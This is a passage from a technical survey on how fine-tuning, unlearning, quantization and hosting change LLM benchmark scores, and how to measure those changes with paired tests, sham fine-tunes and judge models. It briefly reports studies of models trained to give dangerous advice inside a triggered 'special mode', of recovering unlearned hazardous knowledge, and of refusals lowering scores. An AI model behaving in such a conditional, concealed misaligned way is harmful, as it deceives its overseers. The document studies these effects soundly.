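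Nie and colleagues ran a similar risk. Their training examples told the model to reply with a single whole number and no explanation, and a model that answered GSM8K the same way would skip its working and get many problems wrong. They scored GSM8K with the flexible-extract filter, which cannot make up for missing working. The small GSM8K losses suggest that the model mostly did not answer this way.

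### Refusals count as errors

Safety training is supposed to make a model decline some requests, and a harness has no category for declining. In generative scoring, a refusal usually contains no answer to extract and scores zero. If *r* is the share of questions that a model refuses and *a* is its accuracy on the rest,

score = (1 − *r*) × *a*

Suppose a baseline model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A safety-trained copy has the same knowledge but refuses 60 of the questions, including 42 it would have answered correctly, so its score is 65.8% instead of 70.0%. Removing the refusals would raise the score by 4.2 points, which would look like a gain in ability.

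On MMLU, refusals are also most likely in subjects such as virology and computer security, where a question can resemble a request for help with something dangerous. If a model refused 30 of the 100 computer security questions and would otherwise have got 70% of those 30 right, its score in that subject would fall by 21 points, but its overall MMLU score would fall by only 0.15 points.

Log-likelihood scoring gives the model no chance to refuse, so a safety-trained model could lose several points on the generative version of a benchmark and none on the log-likelihood version. Such a gap suggests refusals, but the change of format can also produce one, so someone has to read the replies to identify the cause.

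The remedy is to count refusals separately. O'Brien and colleagues did this in one of their tests of misaligned behavior, where the grading model had separate labels for refusals, incoherent replies, satire and off-topic replies. For a capability benchmark, a researcher can report how many questions each model refused, along with the delta on the questions both models answered. That delta is a fair comparison on those questions, but it doesn't show what a model knows about the questions it refused. The ordinary delta is still worth reporting, because someone who needs an answer is no better off with a refusal than with a mistake.

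### Training data that resembles the test

Practice on similar questions raises a benchmark score and can hide a loss elsewhere. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, O'Brien and colleagues trained every version of their model on the same 200,000 conversations. These included 50,000 multiple-choice science questions in the style of GPQA and another 100,000 conversations that emphasized following precise instructions, which IFEval tests. The versions can be compared fairly with one another, but not with the base model on GPQA-Diamond or IFEval, because the difference in scores would combine the effects of practice with any damage from the special documents. For example, a three-point gain from practice would cancel out a three-point loss of science knowledge.

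A forgetting test can resemble the training material in less obvious ways. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a check for forgetting in a one-billion-parameter Gemma model and counts StepGame among the tests outside the training material. But StepGame tests reasoning about the relative positions of objects, and the model was trained on compass directions. A higher StepGame score might reflect a real transfer of skill, but a steady score would be weak evidence that unrelated abilities had survived. PIQA, which the same check includes, is a better choice because it covers everyday physical tasks.

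*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on mathematics and measures forgetting on five commonsense benchmarks. It excludes two others, WinoGrande and BoolQ, because their scores rose, on the grounds that a gain reflects transfer from the new training, not forgetting. But if researchers drop every benchmark that improves, only losses can remain. Even if training had no effect, about half of the benchmarks would fall slightly by chance, and their average would look like forgetting. This bias matters less when comparing two training methods on the same benchmarks, but the measured loss is not a fair estimate for either method. Choosing unrelated benchmarks before training avoids the problem.

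### What unlearning does to a score

Unlearning is the hardest case for a before-and-after comparison because the researcher wants accuracy to fall sharply on one topic and stay the same on everything else. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove the material in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. To check whether the model kept related knowledge, they used three MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that the model lost under six of the methods.

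| Method | Loss on the target | Loss on neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| RSV | −0.5% | 0.0% |

A model that loses 55 to 59% of its accuracy is reduced to guessing. Gradient ascent did this on both the target and neighbor questions and also badly damaged the model's ordinary writing, so its low target score reflects a general collapse rather than selective forgetting. RSV changed almost nothing. Every method that clearly lowered the target score also lowered the neighbor score. RMU had the widest gap between the two, but it still reduced accuracy on the neighbor questions by more than a quarter.

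An overall MMLU score would hide most of this damage, because the three neighboring subjects supply only about 410 of the benchmark's 14,000 questions. If the original model got about 60% of those questions right, RMU's loss on them is about 17 points. If the other 54 subjects stayed the same, the MMLU score would fall by only half a point, well inside a two-point equivalence margin. An unchanged MMLU score therefore can't show that unlearning removed only its target. The neighboring subjects need a separate comparison, and even then 410 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a point or two. An overall score can also hide changes after ordinary fine-tuning, such as a loss in culture offset by a gain in mathematics.

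A low target score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because training can change which option the model ranks first while leaving the knowledge in the weights. For example, a model that had learned to answer "A" to every question about viruses would score about 25% on them even if it still knew everything it knew before.

Several research groups have found that knowledge that seemed to be gone reappeared after later changes to the weights. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, accuracy on the target knowledge partly returned for all five methods that had changed the model substantially without wrecking it. Little came back in models that had collapsed, but that doesn't show thorough removal, since such models can't answer much of anything. More encouragingly, *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method after which one kind of later change to the weights did not consistently recover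 the target knowledge.

A model that seems to recover unlearned material may instead be learning it afresh. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, recommends comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that never had the knowledge. There is reason to think some of the knowledge remained only if the unlearned model regains it faster than the reference model learns it.

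Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed the sensitivity of the models' weights to each kind of text. With DPO, accuracy on the neighboring subjects fell by only 6.6%, but the internal change was more than twice as large for neighboring text as for target text. This may reflect damage that the questions did not detect, or it may have no practical effect. Across the 12 methods, comparisons of internal change between target and neighbors were almost uncorrelated with the same comparisons of accuracy loss. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend treating the internal measure as a reason for further tests, not as a substitute for them.

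Harmon and colleagues say that when a right answer turns wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, the model may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it under that prompt, and that a gain may only mean that existing knowledge has become easier to bring out. A default run also does not show how capable a model could become with further training, so OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) trained the company's open-weight model for maximum ability before measuring it.

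### A sham fine-tune on neutral data

Any fine-tuning disturbs a model somewhat, whatever the training examples contain. To separate this general effect from the effect of the content, a researcher can train a second copy of the baseline in the same way on neutral data. This is a sham fine-tune, and it plays the part of a placebo in a drug trial. The total change then splits into two parts:

modified − baseline = (modified − sham) + (sham − baseline)

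A retrained model's change in score combines the effect of the training content with the effect of having trained the model at all. Nie and colleagues built nearly the control needed to separate them. They trained a copy on the same survey questions with every rating unchanged and used it as the reference in their behavioral tests. However, they compared MMLU and GSM8K scores with those of the untrained original. Falcon's MMLU loss of 2.25 points could therefore come from lowering particular values or simply from long training on one-number answers. If the control copy had also lost two points, changing the values would account for almost none of Falcon's loss.

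O'Brien and colleagues' neutral controls show how much difference a sham treatment can make, although they measured misaligned behavior, not ability. They made three sets of harmless documents about the special mode. In one set the mode makes the AI talk about baking, in another about the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the third it changes nothing.

| Content of the documents | Fall in dangerous advice | Fall in other misaligned behavior |
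|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behavior confined to the special mode | 31.5 points | 20.25 points |
| Harmless topics | 9.33 points | 13.33 points |

The harmless documents produced almost a third of the effect on dangerous advice and about two thirds of the effect on other behavior. Without this comparison, O'Brien and colleagues would have attributed the whole reduction to the documents about unsafe behavior.

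The sham training has to match the real training in everything but content, including the number of examples, their length, the learning rate and the format of the answers. This control is necessary for causal claims, such as "safety training lowers MMLU scores by two points". It is unnecessary for deciding whether to use a particular modified model, because the total change is what users will experience.

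### Several training runs

Training has its own randomness, mainly in the order of the examples and the starting values of any added components, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time. Geng and colleagues saw a 4.1-point change in strict GSM8K score with a second random seed, which is larger than any of Nie and colleagues' deltas.

The study of compass directions says that log-likelihood scoring guarantees full reproducibility because it involves no random sampling. At best, this is true of scoring the same saved model again. A second training run produces a different model, and only the spread between runs shows how much the result depends on chance.

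O'Brien and colleagues tested this unintentionally when they repeated their main recipe with freshly drawn documents for an experiment on the amount of training data. The new model gave dangerous advice in 26% of tests, compared with 21% for the first. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, bad behavior stayed inside the special mode with some seeds and spread with others. Instruction-following ability, by contrast, rose steadily in every run. One seed might have been enough to measure that ability, but nobody could have known this without running several.

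The error bars on the eight benchmarks come from five versions of the fine-tuning data, which differ in writing style. All five versions start from the same earlier training, so the bars leave out any variation from repeating that stage. The bars show one standard error, but with five values a 95% interval extends almost 2.8 standard errors either side of the average. Two results whose bars look clearly separate may therefore not differ significantly.

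The obvious reason for using few seeds is the computing time that training requires. Each full training run of the 120-billion-weight model took about 690 chip-hours on top-end hardware. Three to five seeds are practical for a small model with an adapter, which Nie and colleagues trained in about three hours on one chip. Researchers should report the delta for each seed as well as the average, and decide on the number of seeds beforehand. Otherwise, they could train many copies and present only the luckiest one.

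### Lenient scoring and a held-out test

Strozzi suggests three ways to keep format learning out of a delta: a prompt that reliably gets the required format from the original model, a scoring method that accepts any clear answer, or tasks with only free-form answers. Harmon and colleagues used the first method, giving their base models a few worked examples purely to demonstrate the format. Any method should give both models a fair chance of having a correct answer recognized.

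Lenient scoring by a grading model risks favoritism. In Strozzi's study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test tasks, produced the solutions used for training and graded the results, so it might have given higher scores to models that had learned to write like it. To check this, Strozzi had GPT-5.4, from a different company, grade the same replies. The two graders agreed on at least 93% of the replies for every model, and the direction of each main finding stayed the same. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, though both graders could still favor the same style.

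A held-out test uses questthat played no part in training, but such tests vary in how closely they resemble the training data. None of Strozzi's 200 test tasks appeared in the training set, but the same model had written both sets, and they covered the same 40 skills. High scores therefore show that the fine-tuned models can handle new tasks of a familiar kind. Nie and colleagues tested their copies first on survey statements that had not appeared in training and then on the Reddit quarrels, which differ in source and format. For all three models, lowering the value of conformity worked on the first test but failed on the second, so testing on the survey statements alone would have made the results look too good.

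The most informative held-out test of general ability differs from the training data in authors, answer format and topic. For unlearning, the test's topic should instead be as close as possible to the target without including it, because unintended losses are most likely there.

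## What public records and published claims show

Most of the score comparisons people see arise outside experiments, when someone submits a compressed or merged model to a leaderboard, a vendor publishes a recovery percentage on a model card, or a hosting company serves an open model under its original name. These records cover many more models than controlled studies do, but nobody chose the models to be representative.

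### An atlas of compressed models

Singh collected public item-level results for compressed models and compared them with results for the originals. His atlas has 1,707 comparisons, each covering one pair of models on one task. Of these, 1,398 use results from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and most involve compressed copies of 2023 models that users had submitted. The leaderboard's results are still available in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which holds about 7,000 datasets. The other 309 comparisons come from Red Hat's tests of its own compressed copies of Llama-3.1, with 8 to 405 billion weights.

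Singh matched items by their full prompts. In another 36 cases, the original and the compressed model had no items in common. A visitor to the leaderboard could have subtracted their scores on the same benchmark without knowing that the models had answered different questions.

| | Leaderboard archive | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median size of the delta | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
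| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few differences are both significant and smaller than two points.)

Across the whole atlas, the median flip rate is 5.4 times the median delta. The ratio is almost the same in the two sources, and Singh concludes that the effects of older and newer compression methods are hidden to the same degree.

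That conclusion is doubtful, because the ratio depends on the number of questions in the test. Most of the tasks in the atlas are parts of benchmarks. Single MMLU subjects make up 1,311 of the leaderboard comparisons, and parts of BBH make up 192 of Red Hat's. On a 100-question subject with a flip rate of 13.7%, about 14 answers flip. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the median delta is about 2.5 points, and the ratio is about 5.5. On all 14,000 MMLU questions, the same flip rate would typically produce a delta of 0.2 points and a ratio of about 65. Chance flips on short tests could therefore explain most of the factor of five.

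Many comparisons are inconclusive because the tests are short. At a flip rate of 14%, it takes more than 2,000 items to show equivalence within two points, and no MMLU subject has that many. The 69% figure therefore mainly describes scores on single subjects, not the overall MMLU scores that model cards usually report.

The atlas also has 145 comparisons in which the two models have exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of them the models differ on individual items. The most extreme case is a 4-bit copy of Baize, a 2023 chat model, tested on 198 geography questions. Both versions got 85 right, but the copy missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and got 34 right that the original had missed. Exact ties are common on short tests, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the copy was as good as the original.

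### What the atlas leaves out

A leaderboard comparison exists only if someone submitted both the original model and its compressed copy, and Red Hat tested its own products. Singh therefore describes the atlas as a record of the publicly available evidence, not a sample of compressed models.

The lower flip rate in Red Hat's results doesn't prove that compression methods improved. The two sources tested different models on different benchmarks, and either difference could have lowered the rate.

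The leaderboard's GSM8K results have another problem. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which explains why the company replaced the first version, reports that generation stopped at a colon, unfairly lowering the scores of many wordy models. When this cut off both models' replies, the item usually counted as wrong for both and could not flip. Singh's median GSM8K flip rate of 7.7% may therefore be too low. In his own experiment, copies made with two different 4-bit methods differed on 18 to 29% of GSM8K items, though this compares compressed models with each other rather than with the originals. GSM8K may need considerably more items than his planning table suggests.

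Singh's first version of the atlas also had a selection problem. His program checked only the newest run of each model and skipped the pair if the prompts didn't match. This removed 11 pairs, all because someone had later retested the compressed copy. A second fault made the program miss correct-or-incorrect scores in newer files. After he fixed both, the atlas grew from 1,155 to 1,707 comparisons, and the share of leaderboard comparisons with a significant difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. He found the faults by writing new code from the protocol rather than rerunning the old code, which would have reproduced the same numbers.

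### An audit of 16 claims

Singh also examined published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. He set the rules in advance and searched research papers, official model cards and vendors' technical pages. He found 17 claims, then dropped one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a numerical result, such as the percentage of the original score that the model kept. None released item-level results for the tasks its claim was about, though three Red Hat model cards released them for other tasks.

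Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically:

- The paper on the 8-bit method LLM.int8() and a Meta blog post on compressed Llama models show their main evidence only as charts.
- A documentation page for vLLM gives results on 250 items but no baseline run.
- A vLLM blog post, whose authors include Kübler and Kurtić, shows its baseline only in a figure.
- The AWQ paper makes its claim about image captions, which get graded scores, so no item is simply right or wrong.

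Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten had enough items for an equivalence test with a two-point margin, and also with a one-point margin. The exception was the claim in the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items. Singh estimated that it needed 2,010 for the two-point margin, assuming a flip rate of 13%. At a rate below 11.9%, 1,838 would have been enough. His formula gives slightly low counts, as explained earlier, but the other ten claims have enough items even after correcting for this.

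The audit does not call any claim false, and Singh thinks several are very probably correct. Having enough items does not show that a claim is true, because someone still has to run the test. In these sources, the developers had usually tested enough items but had not set a standard for their claim or published the results others would need to check it.

The audit has weak points. No source reported a flip rate, so Singh used rates from the atlas. For two papers on pruning, the closest match under his rules was a group of 4-bit quantized models. He also pooled the items behind each claim across benchmarks, so a claim that no individual benchmark score fell could have enough items in total but too few on the smaller benchmarks. Sixteen sources are too few to describe the whole field.

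Singh's count of undersized evaluations also changed, from one to five, then to four, and finally back to one. He got the higher counts by treating the largest delta in each source as that source's chosen margin, which he later recognized as a mistake. Four was the published figure for ten days.

### The five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone who claims that two models are equivalent should do five things:

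1. Declare a margin before the run.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate next to the delta.
4. State how many items the evaluation used and how many it needed.
5. Release the item-level results.

Singh illustrates the standard with GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five calibration samples. An ordinary report would give GSM8K scores of 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 points. The fuller report adds that 17.66% of the items flipped and that the comparison used 1,000 items, fewer than the 2,730 required for a two-point margin. Adding these figures required no new model runs. However, the example does not complete the second step, because he gives a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 points but no equivalence test result.

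The last line probably offers the most benefit for the effort. Item-level results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes, and they let a reader choose a different margin, calculate the flip rate or look for a faulty answer filter. The standard doesn't include a null run or a full list of settings, though both would help.

### Luck in the best of many variants

Fine-tuning and merging take so little compute that one person can make dozens of variants and publish the best. The published score is then partly luck, even if each variant was tested honestly.

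Suppose someone makes 20 variants of a model that scores 70% on a 1,000-item test, and none of them is truly better or worse than the original. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. If the scores varied independently, the highest of the 20 would on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, an apparent gain of 2.7 points.

Variants of one model answer the same questions in similar ways, so their scores vary less than that. If any two of the models differ on 10% of the items, the standard error of the difference between them is one point. Each model contributes half of the variance, which gives it a standard error of about 0.7 points. The expected gain from luck is then as follows:

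| Variants tried | If scores were independent | If any two models differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

Testing the winner and the original on new questions would expose the luck, but repeating the same test without sampling would not, because the winner did answer more of these 1,000 questions correctly. A reader also needs to know how many variants the developer tried, because a 1.3-point gain means more if it came from a single attempt.

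Hugging Face evaluated more than 7,500 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard in about a year. Some users submitted many variants at once, and several of the top models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The company responded by letting users vote on which models to test first. It also found signs that some newer models had trained on benchmark questions or very similar ones, particularly from GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

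When Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to new benchmarks in 2024, it named five models from the old top ten whose rankings stayed fairly stable. Some models that had done well on GSM8K scored close to zero on the hardest MATH problems. Luck, contamination, real differences in difficulty and MATH's strict answer format could all have contributed to these changes, so they do not measure how much of the old scores was luck. The company retired the leaderboard in March 2025, according to an announcement by burtenshaw, a staff member.

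Companies have also selected among variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. It describes an undisclosed policy that let a few companies test many variants in private and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors too high on average. Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so part of the top variant's lead may have been real.

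### The same model from different hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may compress the model or run it in different software without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from the model's replies alone. The tester gives the same prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy of the released weights, with sampling turned on, and collects several replies to each. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates

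distance = similarity within the host's replies + similarity within the reference's replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

where each term is an average. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation with pairs of samples that both come from the reference. In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials.

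In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies, for less than a dollar per check. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights, whether those weights were run at 16-bit or 32-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's versions failed, as did three of Amazon's. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the released weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes that could affect the output. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and says that no host saw the results before publication.

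A hosted model can fail the test without being worse. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. The test also detected very small modifications, such as 42 steps of fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on code, which detectably changed how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. The method is therefore useful for checking whether a host serves the original weights, but too strict for judging whether a modified model is good enough.

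*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method that needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The tester generates about 100 replies with a local reference model and checks where the hosted model's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The method requires the reference model's probabilities, which anyone running the open weights can obtain.

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a 2026 post on the blog collectgarbage, applied Gao and colleagues' test to two newer models. Two hosts served 4-bit copies of GLM 5.2, which its developer released in 8 bits, and both copies differed significantly from the developer's own service. DeepSeek trained the other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for 4-bit use, and neither of the two 4-bit services tested differed significantly from DeepSeek's own.

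The GLM copies succeeded in 82 and 85 of 90 attempts at hard mathematics problems, compared with 88 for the developer's service. This is weak evidence of damage, because the 90 attempts were three tries at each of 30 problems, and the blog had kept only problems that the developer's service had already solved once, which favors that service. The planned main result, a higher rate of replies that ran to the length limit without an answer, was not significant. The effect on cost was clearer, as one host charged 32% less per token than the developer but cost 11% more per solved problem.

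OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosts, publishes benchmark scores for each host. In *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026), a developer who runs an AI assistant through the service collected its scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash on September 7, 2026. The scores are averages over 32 days. The benchmarks include TAU-Bench Airline, which tests whether a model can use software tools correctly.

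| Host | Declared precision | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not declared | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 8-bit | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Reka AI | 4-bit | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| DigitalOcean | Not declared | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 4-bit | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 8-bit | 70.5% | 70.8% |

Most hosts scored between 84 and 90% on GPQA Diamond, whatever precision they declared. The three low scores in the table come from a 4-bit host, an 8-bit host and one that declared no precision, so declared precision predicts the scores poorly. The hosts' software is a more likely cause. Moustafa found that a few hosts, including DigitalOcean, mishandled the setting that controls how long the model reasons. Other hosts sometimes returned tool calls as plain text, so the tools never ran. The problems seem specific to each model, because DigitalOcean scored 89.6%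 on GPQA Diamond with GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the best results for that model.

OpenRouter has a commercial interest in these comparisons because its business is sending requests to the companies it scores. Its model pages, such as *Qwen3.8 27B*, combine benchmark scores with availability figures and explain that OpenRouter switches to the next-best host when one returns an error. This interest could encourage accurate scores, since customers want good hosts, but outsiders would need the item-level results to check them. Without those or the number of runs, differences of a point or two between hosts mean little. A 15-point gap on GPQA Diamond is about 30 of its 198 questions, too large to dismiss as noise.

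If a researcher used DigitalOcean's score as the baseline and ran an undamaged compressed copy in software that worked as well as DeepSeek's, compression would appear to raise the GPQA score by 15 points.

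## Whether benchmark changes predict quality in other tasks

People use language models to write explanations, programs and summaries, or to carry out tasks with software tools, but rarely to answer four-option exam questions. A small change in default benchmark scores helps them only if performance on these tasks also changes little. Several research groups have tested whether this holds for compressed models, but there is much less evidence for retrained models.

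### Equal accuracy, worse conversation

Early evidence on whether benchmark changes predict quality in other tasks was discouraging. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran their compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored their answers to 80 questions and a follow-up to each out of ten. Most of the compressed models had stayed within a percentage point of the original's benchmark accuracy.

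| Model | Original, 16-bit | Lowest and highest compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.38 | 6.02 to 6.38 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.52 | 6.44 to 6.86 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.43 | 6.80 to 7.23 |
| Yi 6B | 6.19 | 5.75 to 6.10 |
| Yi 34B | 7.39 | 7.05 to 7.34 |

Every copy of the two largest models scored below its original. The losses were larger on the follow-up questions, up to 10% for Llama-2 70B. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found that only the 16-bit model correctly explained what happens to a satellite that slows down, and that the 4-bit copy ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence.

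These results are noisy. One 13B copy gained 0.35 points, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The 70B copy with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations lost 0.21 points, although this method had caused almost no flips. All copies of a model also share one baseline score, so if the baseline scored high by chance, every copy would look worse. The largest losses, of 0.4 to 0.6 points, are harder to attribute to noise. They show that a copy can write worse despite near-equal accuracy, but not how often this happens with newer models and compression methods.

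### A judge model with known noise

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) tests its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, before relying on it. The study uses 220 prompts, made up of 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 in Chinese, 60 short Python functions, 40 arithmetic word problems and 40 hard problems (27 in multi-step mathematics and 13 in programming). The judge is given one prompt and one reply at a time and rates the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct).

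The unmodified model answers every prompt twice, with sampling turned on. The score for each reply from a modified model is then

score = rating of the reply − average rating of the two baseline replies

The second baseline reply reduces the effect of luck. In a pilot with only one baseline reply, half of the variance in the scores was shared by all the modified models.

Two comparisons should give zero. The first compares two sets of baseline replies, and for Qwen2.5-7B it gave −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The second uses speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. It gave +0.05. A clear difference here would point to a software fault, and this check exposed two such faults during development.

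Kaplan also checked that the judge could detect real damage. Two versions of Qwen that ran only 15 of the model's 28 layers lost 1.07 and 1.67 points, compared with 0.59 and 1.05 in earlier tests. The judge put them in the right order, but the larger losses show how much the result depends on the prompts and sampling.

The equivalence margin, set before the run, was 0.3 points. The table gives the average change in rating.

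| Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | Qwen2.5-7B, 3-bit | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| English explanations | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
| Python functions | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Chinese explanations | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Hard problems | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
| All prompts | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

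Over all prompts, both 4-bit copies were equivalent to their originals. Kaplan's summary extends this result to Chinese, but the interval for Qwen's Chinese replies runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so the 40 prompts were too few to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

The 3-bit Qwen copy lost 1.1 points on hard problems but only 0.1 on word problems, which resemble GSM8K. Someone who had tested only the word problems would have missed nearly all the damage because they were too easy. The judge gave every baseline reply a 7, and the 3-bit copy matched the original on 39 of 40. Harder or more numerous word problems can reveal such damage. Kurt, for example, measured a nine-point loss on GSM8K at 3 bits.

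A program also checked the answers to the hard problems. The unmodified Qwen model solved 19 of the 27 mathematics problems on its first attempt and 15 on its second. The 4-bit copy solved 18 and the 3-bit copy 12. Across all 40 hard problems, the unmodified model's two attempts had the same outcome, right or wrong, on 31. The 4-bit copy matched the first attempt on 35 and the 3-bit copy on 27. Counting flips between right and wrong in sampled answers would therefore barely have distinguished the 3-bit copy from a second run of the unmodified model, even though the 3-bit copy solved clearly fewer problems.

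Closeness to the original model's token probabilities also predicted quality poorly. Kaplan measured the same overlap that Helcig and colleagues use to define a distribution-lossless model. For the 3-bit Qwen copy, the overlap was lower on English explanations than on hard problems, yet the explanations lost less quality. Changing a word in an explanation often does no harm, while a calculation with a different digit is usually wrong. In an earlier experiment, replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23% of the time, compared with 3% for replacing a punctuation mark.

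The check on speculative decoding should have found no difference for Llama, but it found one of −0.14 points, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Kaplan could not find the cause. An error of that size matters little compared with a loss of 1.84 points, but it is larger than the 0.10 points that the 4-bit Llama copy lost.

### Broader tests that agreed with the harness

Kurtić and colleagues ran three kinds of test on their compressed Llama-3.1 models outside the leaderboard benchmarks. In Arena-Hard, a judge model assesses replies to 500 difficult prompts. HumanEval tests programming, and RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table shows the change, in points, for the models with 4-bit weights.

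| Model | Newer leaderboard set | Arena-Hard | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 70B | −1.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| 405B | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.7 | Not run |

Compressed models with small losses on the leaderboard also had small losses on other tasks. The largest drop on Arena-Hard was 2.8 points, for the 8-bit integer copy of the 405B model. Kurtić and colleagues point out that the 95% intervals overlap for every copy, but overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence. They also note that many users distrusted a compressed version of the 405B model when it came out, though its score from user votes on Chatbot Arena was later close to the original's.

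The leaderboard was less useful for choosing between GPTQ and AWQ, which had nearly the same scores on it but differed by 2.9 points on chat and programming for the 8B model. Part of that gap came from a 4.1-point difference on HumanEval, or about seven of its 164 problems, so the gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Long texts and languages other than English

A task with many steps gives a damaged model more chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its compressed copy does so 98% of the time. On one-step questions, the copy scores one point lower. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, the original succeeds 82% of the time and the copy 67%, a loss of 15 points. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them.

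A single wrong number can spoil the rest of a solution, even if the later tokens closely match the original model's. The text doesn't have to drift steadily away from the original. Kaplan found that the 3-bit Qwen copy agreed with the original model just as well on its own replies as on the original model's.

Long inputs can also reveal damage that doesn't show up with short ones. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on long written answers. Averaged over all tasks, two 8-bit methods each lowered scores by less than a point. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. The 4-bit copies that passed Kaplan's test also used NF4, but that test used much shorter texts.

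Most of the large losses come from particular combinations of model and format. With NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on ONERULER, a test of finding a fact in a long text in 26 languages, while Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which Kaplan also tested, gained an average of 0.6 points across all of Mekala and colleagues' tasks. The 59-point loss is worth checking in a second program, because it was measured in vLLM, where a bug probably caused the 39-point drop that Kübler and colleagues found in a similar model.

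Mekala and colleagues suggest that Kurtić's RULER averages may hide losses on the longest inputs. Their own results support this, with average losses from 4-bit quantization of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. But the worst of those results came from NF4, which Kurtić and colleagues didn't test, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

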